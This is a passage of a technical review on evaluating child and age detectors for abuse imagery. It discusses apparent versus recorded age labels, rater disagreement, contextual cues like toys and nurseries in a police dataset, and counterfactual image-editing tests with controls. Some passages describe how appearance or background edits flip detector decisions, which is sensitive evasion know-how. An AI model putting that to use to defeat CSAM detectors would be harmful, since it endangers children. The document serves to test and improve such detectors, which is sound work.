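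The 2017 study by Kloess and colleagues measured how often coders agreed on whether an image was an illegal image of a child. Pairs of coders gave the same answer for 87 to 95 per cent of the images, but mostly for images that neither considered illegal. Of the images that at least one of the two marked as illegal, both marked only 30 to 60 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, ranged from 0.39 to 0.73. The question combined age with a judgement of the content, so these figures don't show how much of the disagreement was about age, though the coders said they struggled most with the ages of adolescents.

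### Biases in apparent age

Averaging over more raters removes random disagreement but not errors that the raters share. Davis and Attard‐Johnson asked 68 observers to estimate the ages of 22 women aged 18 to 21, photographed with and without make-up and a face mask. The estimates were about two years too high for bare faces and four years too high for women wearing both. Individual observers' average errors ranged from 2.3 years too low to 15 years too high.

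Davis and Attard-Johnson cite earlier research in which make-up made 20-year-old women look 1.4 years older but women of 40 and 50 look 1.5 years younger. One proposed explanation is that people associate make-up with adulthood. If so, people use make-up as a shortcut when judging age, and a detector trained on their answers can learn the same shortcut.

Smiling has a similar effect. Ganel and Goodale (2021), in *The effect of smiling on the perceived age*, found that smiling makes people aged 20 to 39 look older, probably because it wrinkles the skin around the eyes, but not people aged 60 to 79. Ganel, Sofer and Goodale (2022), in *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated*, compared 30 students with 21 age-estimation programs. When women under 40 smiled instead of holding a neutral expression, the students' average error rose from 4.5 to 5.0 years and the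 programs' from 4.6 to 6.9. The programs date from 2020 to 2022, and Ganel's group now considers the comparison probably outdated.

Studies differ on whether people overestimate or underestimate women's ages. In APPA-REAL, a collection of almost 8,000 photographs with both apparent and recorded ages, people tended to overestimate them. In the 2022 study by Ganel and colleagues, which used different photographs, observers underestimated women's ages more than men's, especially among older people. A correction calculated from one collection could therefore make the labels in another less accurate.

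There is less evidence on ethnicity. Clapes, Bilici and colleagues (2018), in *From Apparent to Real Age*, added ethnicity, sex, make-up and expression to the APPA-REAL labels and found consistent differences between apparent and recorded age for some of these attributes. But many studies of human judgement, including those by Ferguson and Wilkinson and by Davis and Attard-Johnson, use almost only white faces. There is also some evidence that people judge ages better within their own ethnic group, so the raters' ethnicity matters as well as that of the people pictured.

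### The case for each label

The main argument for recorded age is that most rules exist to protect people who are actually under 18. A sixteen-year-old who looks 20 needs the protection as much as one who looks 14. If the labels are based on apparent age, the test counts the one who looks 20 as an adult, and a detector that misses every teenager who looks like an adult can get a perfect score. Recorded age also doesn't depend on who the raters were or what ages they associate with make-up.

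One argument for using apparent age is that a photograph may not contain enough information to determine recorded age. Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing without Looking*, call the labels in this field inherently ambiguous and note that police experts often turn to the rest of the investigation or to other pictures from the same device. A detector that receives only one image can't use that evidence. If apparent age is the correct answer, the detector only has to judge what a person could judge from the same picture.

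Experiments on APPA-REAL suggest that recorded ages can also be the worse labels for training. In *On the effect of age perception biases for real age regression*, Jacques Junior, Ozcinar and colleagues (2019) trained the same network on apparent ages and on recorded ages, and tested both versions against recorded ages. The average error was 9.2 years after training on apparent ages and 10.4 after training on recorded ages. In a modified network the difference was smaller, 7.5 years against 7.9. This is probably because some people look much older or younger than they are, so their recorded ages are partly noise for a network learning from pictures. Errors this large would make both versions useless at the boundary of 18, and the networks are old. Still, a developer can train on apparent ages and test on recorded ones.

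Drawings and generated people have no recorded age, and an age given in a story or a prompt need not match the picture, so the correct answer has to be apparent age. The part of the error due to the difference between apparent and recorded age is then undefined, and only the difference between the estimate and the apparent age remains. A benchmark that mixes photographs with drawings has to use apparent age throughout or report the two groups separately.

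For photographs of real people, a tester who can get both recorded and apparent ages should keep both. The share of recorded minors whom the detector misses measures how often it fails to protect them. Comparing the detector's estimates with apparent ages from crops then helps show whether those minors looked older or something else in the picture changed the answer.

### Keeping the disagreement

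Suppose ten people look at a photograph, and six judge the person to be under 18. A majority vote labels the photograph "child", as if all ten had agreed. Some benchmarks leave out the cases their annotators can't settle, as Kireev and colleagues did with 63 images, but that removes some of the pictures nearest the boundary. A benchmark can instead store the share, 0.6, and test the detector against it.

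If the detector gives a probability, the tester can take the squared difference between that probability and the share of raters who chose the label. Scoring against the majority label instead favors detectors that are more confident than the raters were. Suppose the share is 0.6, so the majority label counts as 1. A detector that answers 0.95 has a squared error of 0.0025 against the majority label and 0.1225 against the share. A detector that answers 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16 against the majority label and zero against the share.

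The share of raters who say "child" limits how often a yes-or-no detector can agree with individual raters. On this photograph, no answer can agree with a randomly chosen rater more than 60 per cent of the time. If p is the share for each image, the best possible agreement over a whole test set is the average of p or 1 − p, whichever is larger for each image. Where that limit is 87 per cent, a detector that scores 85 can improve by at most two percentage points, although its score would look mediocre if compared with 100.

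Developers can use the same idea in training by making the target for each photograph a distribution over ages instead of a single number. If raters place a face anywhere between 15 and 21, the model learns to predict a distribution over that range. Laranjeira and colleagues mention one estimator of apparent age, by Rondeau, that uses label distributions.

Shares from small panels are imprecise. If the true share is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.22 with five raters and about 0.07 with 50. The spread of answers also reflects both uncertainty about the picture and differences between raters, such as the gap of more than three years between two analysts' averages. If each rater's answers are stored separately, the tester can estimate and remove such constant differences. But even a large panel in full agreement only establishes how old the person looks. Fifty raters may all judge a sixteen-year-old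 to be 20, producing a narrow distribution on the wrong side of 18.

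## Contextual cues in images of minors

Researchers don't need a detector to measure how often toys, classrooms and other contextual cues appear with children, because this is a property of the photographs. Some have counted what appears in images held by the police. Others have hidden the people in ordinary photographs and checked how well a classifier could still predict the label.

### Objects and rooms in a police dataset

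The Brazilian Federal Police keep a research collection called the Region-based Annotated Child Pornography Dataset (RCPD). By its creators' criteria, 836 of its 2,138 images are CSAM and 285 are adult pornography. The rest are ordinary pictures, some without people. In 2022, Laranjeira and colleagues set out to describe the collection without seeing it. A police expert handled the images, existing models extracted signals from each one, and only aggregate statistics left the police servers. One model detected objects from 80 everyday categories, and another classified the type of scene. Others found faces and estimated ages, and a formula measured skin tone.

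To find out which signals go together, the team used normalised pointwise mutual information:

nPMI = ln[P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))] / −ln P(y)

Here x could be the presence of a teddy bear and y the CSAM label. The nPMI is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if every image with x also has y. In the earlier example of 500 children and 500 adults, half the images contain toys, half show children, and 47.5 per cent do both. Toys and children occur together 1.9 times as often as they would by chance, and the nPMI is 0.93.

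In RCPD, furniture was the most common group of objects after people, and most images were indoors. Most residential scene types correlated positively with the CSAM label. "Nursery" was the most frequent scene label, and "child's room" and "playground" were also in the top 20. Among objects, teddy bears stood out as fairly common and strongly correlated with CSAM. The object detector had few other categories related to childhood, so it could not identify most toys.

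All the CSAM images contain children and many of the others do not, so the teddy bears may accompany children in general rather than abuse in particular. Laranjeira and colleagues expect the correlation to weaken in a dataset with a better balance of images with and without children. This confusion is a problem for anyone studying abuse material, but it is relevant to detectors of children because it suggests that teddy bears predict children. It is little evidence about teenagers, because the CSAM labels define children as people under about 13, and a sixteen-year-old's bedroom may look much like an adult's.

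Some signals were very noisy. "Ice floe" was the third most frequent scene label, and "iceberg", "ice shelf" and "igloo" were also in the top 20. The team had samples checked and found that the "ice floe" and "clean room" labels were wrong. The count of people was far better. The detector found nobody in 521 images, and human annotators found nobody in 508. The age estimator correctly identified 8 to 13 as the largest age group but reported too many young adults. Aggregation cancels random errors but not systematic ones, so the label "nursery" may also be unreliable, since it came from the same scene classifier as "ice floe".

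Annotators had labelled 1,462 of about 2,000 people as white, and the automatic measure also showed mostly light skin. Yet most reported victims of child sexual abuse in Brazil are black and brown girls aged 8 to 14. Forensic experts told the team that most of the material seized in Brazil appears to come from abroad, which might explain the difference. A detector would learn light skin as a shortcut for "child" only if it were more common among the children in the training set than among the adults. But even without that imbalance, a detector trained on a collection like this would have few dark-skinned children to learn from, and its overall accuracy could hide poor results for them.

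### Recognising the room

Laranjeira and colleagues called for scene classifiers designed for investigations, and members of the same research network built one, described in *Leveraging Self-Supervised Learning for Scene Classification in Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (Valois, Macedo and colleagues, 2024). Police agents helped the team choose eight types of indoor scene, including bedrooms, children's rooms and classrooms. The team then collected 407,640 lawful photographs of these scenes and named the dataset Places8. They reasoned, in part, that many pictures of children's rooms on a device suggest that it also holds pictures of children.

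The best model reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy calculated for each scene type, then averaged) of 71.6 per cent on Places8. The police then ran it on a random sample of 615 images from their own files. Of these, 392 were indoors, 118 outdoors, and 105 showed too little of the surroundings to tell. On the indoor images, balanced accuracy fell to 36.7 per cent.

Valois and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the people in the pictures. Few of the training photographs contained people, except in certain scene types, such as dressing rooms, which often had people in them, and children's rooms, which had children. Every image in the police sample contained people, most of them children. The model labelled about a fifth of the living rooms "dressing room" and another fifth "child's room". Here the person determines the label of the room, which is the reverse of the playroom shortcut.

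The evidence is better for dressing rooms than for children's rooms. The model recognised only 28 per cent of real children's rooms and called 52 per cent bedrooms. It should have recognised more of them if the presence of a child strongly favoured the answer "child's room". Still, the scene classifier used on RCPD was also trained on the Places collection, so the earlier statistics may count some ordinary rooms with a child in them as nurseries.

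To make such errors easier to trace, Barros, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Attention over Scene Graphs*, replaced the pixels with a scene graph, a list of statements such as "bed, next to, window". One model generates the list and a second network classifies it. The method scored 81.3 per cent on Places8, compared with 77.7 per cent for the vision-language model LLaVA. It recognised 65 per cent of children's rooms and usually mistook the others for bedrooms.

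The objects that the network weighted most heavily show why. For a child's room, the top ten included the bed, pillow, window, table and chair, all of which were also in the top ten for a bedroom. The only clear sign of childhood was "bear". The 150 object names available to the model that generates the graphs don't include "toy". For classrooms, the five most influential objects were "man", "boy", "woman", "girl" and "person". A room label obtained in this way isn't independent evidence about the people in the room. If a system labelled a room a classroom because it detected a boy, then used that label as further evidence of a child, it would be counting the boy twice.

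Barros and colleagues also trained the network to separate CSAM from other images in RCPD, with a balanced accuracy of 74.3 per cent. In *CSA-Graphs*, Caetano, Laranjeira and colleagues (2026) got a similar 74.5 per cent on the 1,630 images that contain people. Always giving the more common answer would score 51 per cent. Adding body poses raised their result only to 75.3 per cent.

The surroundings alone can't be credited with identifying three-quarters of the images correctly, because the graphs also describe the people. "Girl" and "boy" are among the most frequent objects in the graphs, and each label includes a judgement of age. The graphs also record where each object is, so the network could compare a person's size with that of a bed. Neither study isolates the effect of relative size. Measuring what the surroundings contribute would require deleting every person from the graphs and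 retraining the network. Caetano and colleagues offer the graphs to other researchers on request, so this experiment would not require access to the images.

### Hiding the person

Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test for gender in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, using photographs from two large public collections, COCO and OpenImages. They removed part of the information from every picture, trained a new classifier on what remained, and tested whether it could still predict if annotators had called the person male or female. The table gives the AUROC for COCO; random guessing would score 0.5.

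| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.93 |
| Person only, on a black background | 0.93 |
| Surroundings, with the person's outline blanked out | 0.80 |
| List of the objects in the picture | 0.75 |
| Surroundings, with a box around the person blanked out | 0.71 |
| Positions of the person's joints | 0.65 |
| Size and position of the box, with nothing inside or around it | 0.58 |
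| Average colour of the photograph | 0.58 |

Even the average amounts of red, green and blue in an image predicted gender better than chance. Meister and colleagues think this is because many of the men were on grassy sports fields, while many of the women were photographed close up. On average, women filled 18 per cent of the picture and men 13 per cent. Skateboards and ties were among the objects that best predicted "male". Handbags and teddy bears were among those that best predicted "female", so a teddy bear could mislead a classifier about gender as well as age.

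These patterns appear in more than one dataset. A classifier trained on COCO with the people boxed out scored 0.61 on OpenImages, close to the 0.63 of one trained on OpenImages itself. The gap was larger on COCO, where the classifier trained on OpenImages scored 0.58 and the one trained on COCO scored 0.71. Some of the cues therefore seem to reflect how people photograph men and women in general, and others how a particular dataset was assembled.

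These results don't prove that any particular detector uses the background, and neither does an unbalanced training set. Adding the background hardly improved the score when the person was visible, so a classifier trained on whole photographs might use the background very little. It might also use the background a great deal and still score 0.93, because the person and the background provide overlapping information.

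### The same test for age

A tester of age detectors would start with photographs that each show only one person, because a parent or classmate in the picture is also a cue to age. The labels should come from birth dates or from raters who saw only a crop of the person, so that the setting doesn't influence the labels.

The tester would then cover each person with a box, train a classifier on the covered pictures, and measure how well it separates minors from adults in new ones. A cover that follows the person's outline would reveal the proportions of the body, and in the gender study it raised the score from 0.71 to 0.80. A tight box still reveals the person's size relative to a door or a chair. To test the room alone, the tester could use a box of the same size in every picture, large enough to cover any adult. A second run with tight boxes would show how much relative size adds. However,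 the large box may also hide relevant objects, such as a toy in the person's hands.

Clothing needs a separate comparison. It is a contextual cue, but the person-only pictures include it, so the high score on those pictures doesn't show how much of the prediction comes from the body. A tester could cover the clothes and leave the face and hands visible, then do the reverse. Activities are partly a matter of place, such as a playground, and partly of pose, which a tester can examine using joint positions. In COCO, the poses that the classifier took for male were smaller and more active. When the researchers scaled every pose to the same size and centred it, the score fell from 0.65 to 0.58.

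Camera angle is harder to isolate. Adults often photograph small children from above, so a downward view is a plausible cue, but neither the RCPD statistics nor the gender study measured it. Captions are easier to test because Kireev and colleagues pair each image in their dataset with one. A tester could delete every word that refers to age, such as "toddler" or "girl", and check whether the remaining words still predict the label, as a phrase like "first day of school" probably would.

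The tester should also report the results by age. If surroundings separate toddlers from adults with an AUROC of 0.9 but seventeen-year-olds from twenty-year-olds with only 0.55, an overall AUROC of 0.8 would overstate how well they distinguish minors from adults near the legal boundary. A low score may mean that the surroundings contain little information about age, or that the classifier was too weak to find it.

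### Evidence or shortcut?

If the test finds that rooms and objects predict age, we still have to decide whether a detector should use them. Police staff told Kloess and her colleagues that they look at rooms and toys when a face and body leave them unsure, so they evidently think that people should. Valois and colleagues add that experts depend on the scene most when the resolution is low or people have their backs turned. RCPD includes over 170 images of children whose faces are not visible, and face-based software would miss these children.

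Probability theory partly supports the analysts. A cue multiplies the odds that a person is a child by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of children's pictures that contain the cue divided by the share of adults' pictures that do. For toys in this example, the ratio is 95 per cent divided by 5 per cent, or 19. If the face alone makes a child and an adult equally likely, toys in the picture raise the probability of a child to 95 per cent, so a detector that ignored them would lose useful information.

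But the ratio of 19 is specific to one collection of pictures. On a nursery worker's phone, toys might appear in 95 per cent of the pictures of children and 60 per cent of the pictures of adults. The ratio is then 1.6, and the true probability for the same ambiguous face is 61 per cent, but a detector that learned the old ratio would still classify the face as if the probability were 95 per cent.

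Missing cues cause the opposite error. In the original collection, the absence of toys divides the odds that a person is a child by 19, which lowers an even chance to 5 per cent. In pictures taken in hotels, perhaps 5 per cent of the children and 1 per cent of the adults have toys with them, so the absence of toys is almost no evidence and an even chance falls only to about 49 per cent. The detector would still lower it to 5 per cent, and so would fail to flag a child whose face was ambiguous.

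Analysts can, in principle, correct for this because they know whose device they are examining and can see that a room is a nursery's staff room. A detector that receives one image at a time can't make this correction. It may not recognise the room at all when the images come from a different source, as the fall from 71.6 to 36.7 per cent shows. None of the 392 indoor scenes in the police sample was a classroom, although classrooms made up about 9 per cent of Places8. The frequencies a model learns from public photographs can therefore be badly wrong for the images investigators care about.

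The analysts' own practice is also weaker support than it appears, because the two studies of British police staff measured agreement, not accuracy. They show that analysts use toys and rooms as cues, but not that doing so helps them judge correctly. In the earlier study, Kloess and colleagues also list the ambiguity of context and the victim's stage of development as main sources of difficulty, and "ambiguity of context" was one of three main themes in the later interviews.

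Context is evidence about age when its likelihood ratio differs from 1 and the detector has roughly the right value for that ratio. Relying on context becomes a shortcut when the detector uses a ratio from a different setting or gives the room more weight than a clearly adult face. Neither side is therefore right about context in general. Meister and colleagues reach a compatible view about gender and advise practitioners to decide which cues are permissible for each use.

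### Triage and automatic sanctions

Relying on context is easiest to justify in triage, where the software only decides what a human examiner looks at first. Suppose one picture in a hundred on a seized device shows a child. With a likelihood ratio of 19, the presence of toys raises the probability that a picture shows a child from 1 to 16 per cent. That is a good reason to look at the picture early, and a mistake wastes only a few seconds of the examiner's time.

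The hotel problem remains even here. A picture without toys drops to about 0.05 per cent, and on a device with hundreds of thousands of files the examiner may never reach it, because moving other pictures up the queue moves it down. One remedy is to keep a second queue, ordered by face and body alone, and have the examiner draw from both. A picture of a child in an adult setting then has a fair chance of appearing near the top of at least one.

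For an automatic sanction, such as closing an account, the same 16 per cent is an argument against using context, since 84 of every 100 people flagged because of toys would be adults. Adding evidence from the face would improve the figure, but the remaining errors would affect some adults more than others. A childcare worker photographed at work always appears among toys, so a detector that relies on toys can repeatedly mistake her for a child, and collecting more of her pictures would only make it look more certain. Because the rule she supposedly broke concerns a person's age, she cannot rebut the charge by proving that the room was a playroom.

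The objection to context is therefore stronger for sanctions, unless a person reviews the decision. Hotlines that work to remove CSAM from the internet rely on trained staff for this review, a practice called triple verification. *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026) examines this practice. A platform could also use context to trigger a milder step, such as a request for proof of age. An adult in a playroom can answer that request, but it doesn't help the child in the office, because the detector never flags that child.

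## Experiments that change the surroundings and keep the person

Counting the toys and nurseries in a collection of photographs shows which cues a detector could use. To find out whether the detector does use them, a tester can give it two pictures of the same woman, one with toys and one without, and compare its answers. If nothing else differs between the pictures, any change in the answer is due to the toys. Image generators can now produce such pairs easily, but they often change more than the tester asked for, so most of the work is checking that only the toys differ.

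### Making an edited pair

First the tester chooses one factor and two values for it, such as toys on the floor and no toys. The change must not alter the correct answer. The tester can add a toy box but not a child in the background, because the correct answer would then be "child". Dolls are a poor choice for testing software that works from faces, because the software could mistake a doll for a child. Under the youngest-face rules that Kireev and colleagues used, that mistake could change the decision even if the software's age estimate for the woman did not change.

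The tester then makes a mask m, which is 1 for pixels that may change and 0 for the rest. Segmentation software, which assigns each pixel to an object, can outline the person and the floor for this purpose. A diffusion model fills the region where m is 1. It has learned to remove noise from pictures in many small steps, so it can start from noise and produce content that fits both a text prompt ("wooden toys on a carpet") and the rest of the photograph.

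Many diffusion models compress the whole picture and rebuild it afterwards, which slightly alters the pixels outside the mask too. The tester can undo this by copying the original pixels back:

edited image = m × generated image + (1 − m) × original image

In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues apply the same rule while the model is still generating the image. Their software also creates the mask automatically, from the areas where the developing image differs most from the original.

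The woman's pixels are now the same in both copies, but the new surroundings may change the evidence about her age. For example, she will look smaller if the generator draws a larger chair beside her. Leaving a door or the original chair outside the mask gives both copies the same reference for her size. Light and shadow also need checking, since a person lit by office lamps looks pasted into a sunny playroom.

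*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori et al., 2025) uses three checks on an image editor. An edit that changes nothing should return the original picture, an edit followed by its reverse should do the same, and a separate classifier should find the requested change in the result. The paper also measures how much of the subject's identity survives. For a child detector, people should also estimate the person's age from crops of both copies, without knowing which copy is which. Face-recognition software can't replace these human estimates, because it is built to match photographs of one person taken years apart and may miss that a face has become three years younger.

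Finally, the tester runs the detector on both copies at the same threshold and records the scores and the decisions.

### Controls

A generated patch may be smoother than the rest of the photograph or have a faint seam, and the detector might respond to these flaws instead of the toys. The tester needs a control copy in which the generator redraws the same region without changing what it shows, for example by replacing a bare floor with another bare floor. The tester should compare the copy with toys to this control copy rather than to the original, because both copies have been through the generator.

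*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023), a method for testing general image classifiers, is an early example of this control. The software writes a caption for a photograph, a language model changes one aspect of the caption (the subject, an object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture), and a diffusion model redraws the photograph to match. The test covered 15 categories from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, correctly classified 79.86 per cent of the original pictures, the same share of pictures redrawn from unchanged captions, and 74.01 per cent of the edited pictures. Changing the background had the largest effect.

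Redrawing alone did not hurt ResNet-50's performance, but this control changed the pictures too little. By a standard measure of distance between sets of images, the redrawn pictures were 13.6 from the originals and the edited ones 55.4, so the control could have missed traces that appear only with larger changes. For a third set, Prabhu and colleagues replaced a random word in each caption, which moved the pictures almost as far from the originals (51.6) as the targeted edits did. ResNet-50 lost only one point on this set. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, lost 6.1 points, compared with 8.0 on the targeted edits. Much of CLIP's loss on the targeted edits may therefore have little to do with the particular aspects that the language model selected.

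A control for the toy edit should likewise change about as many pixels as the toys do. The tester could put a potted plant where the toys would go.

Edits in both directions provide another control. Suppose that adding toys to pictures without them changes the average score by a, and that removing toys from pictures with them changes it by r. If toys raise the score by t, and the generator's traces shift it by e in either case, then:

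a = t + e and r = −t + e

t = (a − r) / 2 and e = (a + r) / 2

If adding toys raises the score by 0.20 and removing them lowers it by 0.10, the toys account for 0.15 and the traces of editing raise the score by 0.05 in both cases. A tester who only added toys would overstate their effect by a third. The calculation assumes that toys matter equally in both sets of pictures and that adding and removing them leave similar traces, so it works best when the two sets show similar people and rooms.

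### A design for a child detector

The test needs ordinary photographs of clothed people, one person in each, with permission for this use. Half should show children and half adults. Many should be within a few years of 18, where the face gives the least help, but the set should also include younger children. Each photograph needs a recorded age and an apparent age from raters who saw only a crop. The tester then varies three factors:

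| Factor | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Playroom | Office |
| Objects | Toys | Potted plants |
| Clothing | School uniform | Plain shirt and trousers |

Using every combination of the three factors gives eight pictures per person, or 3,200 pictures for 200 children and 200 adults. Changing one factor at a time would require fewer pictures, but it would miss a detector that reacts only when two cues change together, as in the earlier example with toys and uniforms.

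Software that replaces clothing has to redraw the body's outline, which is evidence of age, and no one should have a generator redraw a child's body. The tester should instead photograph each volunteer in both outfits and use the generator only for the room and the objects.

Suppose the detector gives these decisions for the 200 adults, with setting and clothing held fixed:

| | Flagged with toys | Not flagged with toys |
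|---|---|---|
| Flagged with plants | 6 | 4 |
| Not flagged with plants | 18 | 172 |

The decision changes for 22 adults, a flip rate of 11 per cent. For 18 of them, it changes to "child" when toys replace the plants, and for the other four it changes the other way. If toys made no difference, the flips would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 230 tests. The four contrary flips are probably noise from the edits. The tester can measure that noise by generating the plants twice with different random seeds and counting how often the decision changes.

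A flip is harmful when the detector labels an adult a child after childish surroundings are added, or when it flags a child in the playroom but misses the same child in the office. A report of the test should give the rates of both flips for each factor, by age band, along with the noise rate and the rate when all three factors change at once. It should also give the threshold and the average change in score.

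### What such edits have found in other classifiers

Weng and colleagues tested whether the method finds a shortcut they had planted. They trained three classifiers to judge whether a face is young, using pictures in which smiling matched the age label completely, partly or not at all. Then they added or removed smiles in new pictures. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed on average by 0.32 for the classifier trained with a complete match, 0.17 with a partial match and 0.14 with no match. The changes were similar (0.36, 0.15 and 0.12) for classifiers that detected disease in chest X-rays, with pacemakers as the planted shortcut.

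The numbers are in the right order in both cases, but the last one in each is far from zero, even though those classifiers had no planted shortcut to learn. These averages ignore the direction of each change, so random changes add up instead of cancelling. The edits may also have altered more than the smile, or the classifiers may have responded to wrinkles, which make smiling young adults look older to people too. Without a control edit, a change of 0.14 in an untested classifier would be hard to interpret.

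Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, use software to divide each picture into named segments, edit one segment at a time and tabulate the segments whose edits flip the classifier's decision. They trained a classifier of actions on photographs in which all the climbers were on natural rock. It correctly classified 99 per cent of the training pictures but only 21 per cent of test pictures with other backgrounds, such as indoor climbing walls. Blurring rock caused 46.2 per cent of the flips in the climbing pictures. Making the table required only the training pictures, so a developer with no other pictures could have used it to detect the problem.

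The share of all images in which erasing a segment flips the decision can mislead, though, because common segments have more chances to cause a flip. In another test, Hinns and Martens added watermarks to a tenth of the horse pictures used to train a classifier of horses and zebras. Erasing the watermark flipped the decision in 1.2 per cent of all training images, compared with 5.3 per cent for trees. Among images in which the software found the segment, the figures were 24.5 per cent for watermarks and 16.3 per cent for trees. A tester could also miss a rare cue in a child detector, such as a particular school's uniform, unless they divide the number of flips by the number of pictures that contain the cue.

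The same study replaced water with grass in photographs of rowing boats, and ResNet-50 changed its answer 68.8 per cent of the time for rivers and 71.5 per cent for sea. The study had no control in which the image generator redrew the water as water, so the redrawing itself may explain some of the changed answers. In one picture, the generator also altered the faces of the people in the boat.

Some factors, such as the make of a brain scanner, affect the whole image, so there is no single region to mask. Vigneshwaran and colleagues therefore edited the classifier's internal activations instead of the scans. They trained a generative model on scans from 835 people and used it to remove one attribute at a time from the classifier's second-to-last layer. Removing information about the scanning site clearly lowered the classifier's performance, while removing information about sex hardly changed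 it.

This approach leaves no seams or odd shadows, but it requires access to the network's internals. It also relies on the generative model to remove only the site. If the model also removed signs of the disease, performance would fall even if the classifier used no shortcut. It is somewhat reassuring that performance barely changed when sex was removed, because this shows that the procedure doesn't always damage the classifier. A tester could use the same approach for camera type or image quality, which may also differ between pictures of children and adults.

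The experiments closest to child detection concern gender. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) examines four collections of photographs of people used to measure gender bias. Masking a tenth of the objects, or slightly blurring the background, changed the bias scores by up to 175 per cent for vision-language models that generate text and up to 43 per cent for versions of CLIP. These changes are relative, so a score that starts near zero can more than double without many decisions changing. The results still show that the surroundings can affect a measurement that is supposed to be about the person.

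Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested seven age models in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* and found that appearance edits that left age unchanged pushed some minors' predicted ages over the age threshold.

### Searching for the smallest change

All these tests depend on someone suspecting the right cue. A visual counterfactual explainer instead searches for the smallest realistic change to a picture that flips the classifier's decision, and the tester then looks at what changed.

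The smallest change that flips a classifier's decision is not always informative. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a face that a classifier places on the border between "smiling" and "serious". Faint changes to unrelated pixels may be enough to flip the decision, but an observer would learn more from a clear change to the mouth. The paper's method first trains a smoother copy of the classifier, whose score is less sensitive to tiny irregularities, and uses the copy to guide the search. After each successful search, it locks the feature it changed. If the classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background, and the first search removed the bow tie, the next search has to change something else.

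Other explainers limit what the search can change. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) confines the edit to the regions that matter most to the classifier, because stray details elsewhere lead observers to think the classifier uses them. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) guides the search with concepts that people can name, so the result is easier to describe.

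*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that splits a vision model's internal description of a picture into components, changes one component and draws the result. It is up to 2,000 times faster than earlier methods. It revealed a previously unreported shortcut in a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars on railways. The component behind the shortcut had the automatic label "tracks", but the edited pictures showed that it represented a central view down a receding track, not rails in general. Training the classifier not to use this shortcut raised average accuracy from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent, weighting each combination of car type and track view equally.

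An unrestricted search for changes that flip a child detector's output would often alter the face, which isn't evidence of a shortcut. The developer should lock the person's pixels and let the search alter only the surroundings. The results can suggest what to test in the next designed experiment, but one flipped picture doesn't show how often a cue matters. The pictures also show how to fool the detector, which is a reason not to publish them.

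### When the editor changes the person too

The most serious objection to these experiments is that the image editor may change the person too. A text-guided editor learned from photographs in which toys usually appear with children, so if the tester asks it to add toys around a woman, it may also make her look younger. If her apparent age drops from 19 to 17, a detector that estimates apparent age perfectly will change its answer to "child", and the tester would wrongly conclude that the detector relies on the toys.

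Editors do make unrequested changes of this kind. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave three recent editors 84 portraits of adults and 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a politician or a cleaner. No instruction mentioned race, skin tone or gender. The researchers used two vision-language models to judge the 5,040 results, and 62 to 71 per cent, depending on the editor, were rated as having lighter skin than the original. The share was 72 to 75 per cent for Indian and Black people and 44 per cent for White people. In a separate test, two editors shifted people towards the stereotypical gender for an occupation in about 85 per cent of cases.

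The judges probably exaggerated the change in skin tone. On a scale where 3 means no change, their average scores for a sample of 500 pictures were 3.46 to 3.64, while human raters gave the same pictures 3.18 to 3.22. The human raters also saw lightening, but only about a third as much, and they too saw differences between racial groups. The judges also overrated how well the editor had carried out the instruction, so a tester who relies on them alone will accept some failed edits.

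Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, counted unrequested changes in about a million pictures of celebrities. Six editing models averaged about 25 such changes per 100 instructions, for example turning hair brown when told to cut it into a bob. The worst model made 64 to 68, which raised the average considerably, and the best made about 14 on one of the two collections. These counts are approximate because the software that tracked the changes agreed with human annotators only about 80 per cent of the time.

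If one edit in four is faulty, a measured flip rate of 18 per cent could come entirely from faulty edits, and the true rate could be zero. Nair and colleagues found more unrequested changes in pictures of men, especially dark-skinned men, and of older people, so if a child detector had a higher flip rate for dark-skinned men, that difference might also come from the editor.

Even the image editor that produces the most convincing pictures can still change the person. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) compares ways of editing photographs of the retina. When the researchers chose settings for realism and successful edits, people who compared one method's results with the originals judged them to show different eyes more often than the same eye. A gentler setting preserved the eye's identity and the patient's sex better, and reduced realism and success only slightly.

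Copying the person's original pixels back into the edited image is the most important remedy for edits to the room, because it removes any change to the face or body. It doesn't work for edits that change clothing or add a toy that covers the person's hands. Instructing the editor to preserve the person's appearance is less effective. When Seo and colleagues added descriptions of each person's features to the prompt, one editor's average score for unwanted race change fell by 1.48 points on a five-point scale for Black people and 1.23 for Indian people, but the requested edits also succeeded less well.

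Repeating an experiment with a second image editor tests whether the result depends on the first. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) tests how descriptions of a scene change when an object disappears from it. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with an older generator that works on a different principle and leaves more visible flaws, and the gap between people's and models' descriptions remained. Such agreement is good evidence that a result doesn't come from a quirk of one editor, but two editors trained on photographs of children with toys may share the same error.

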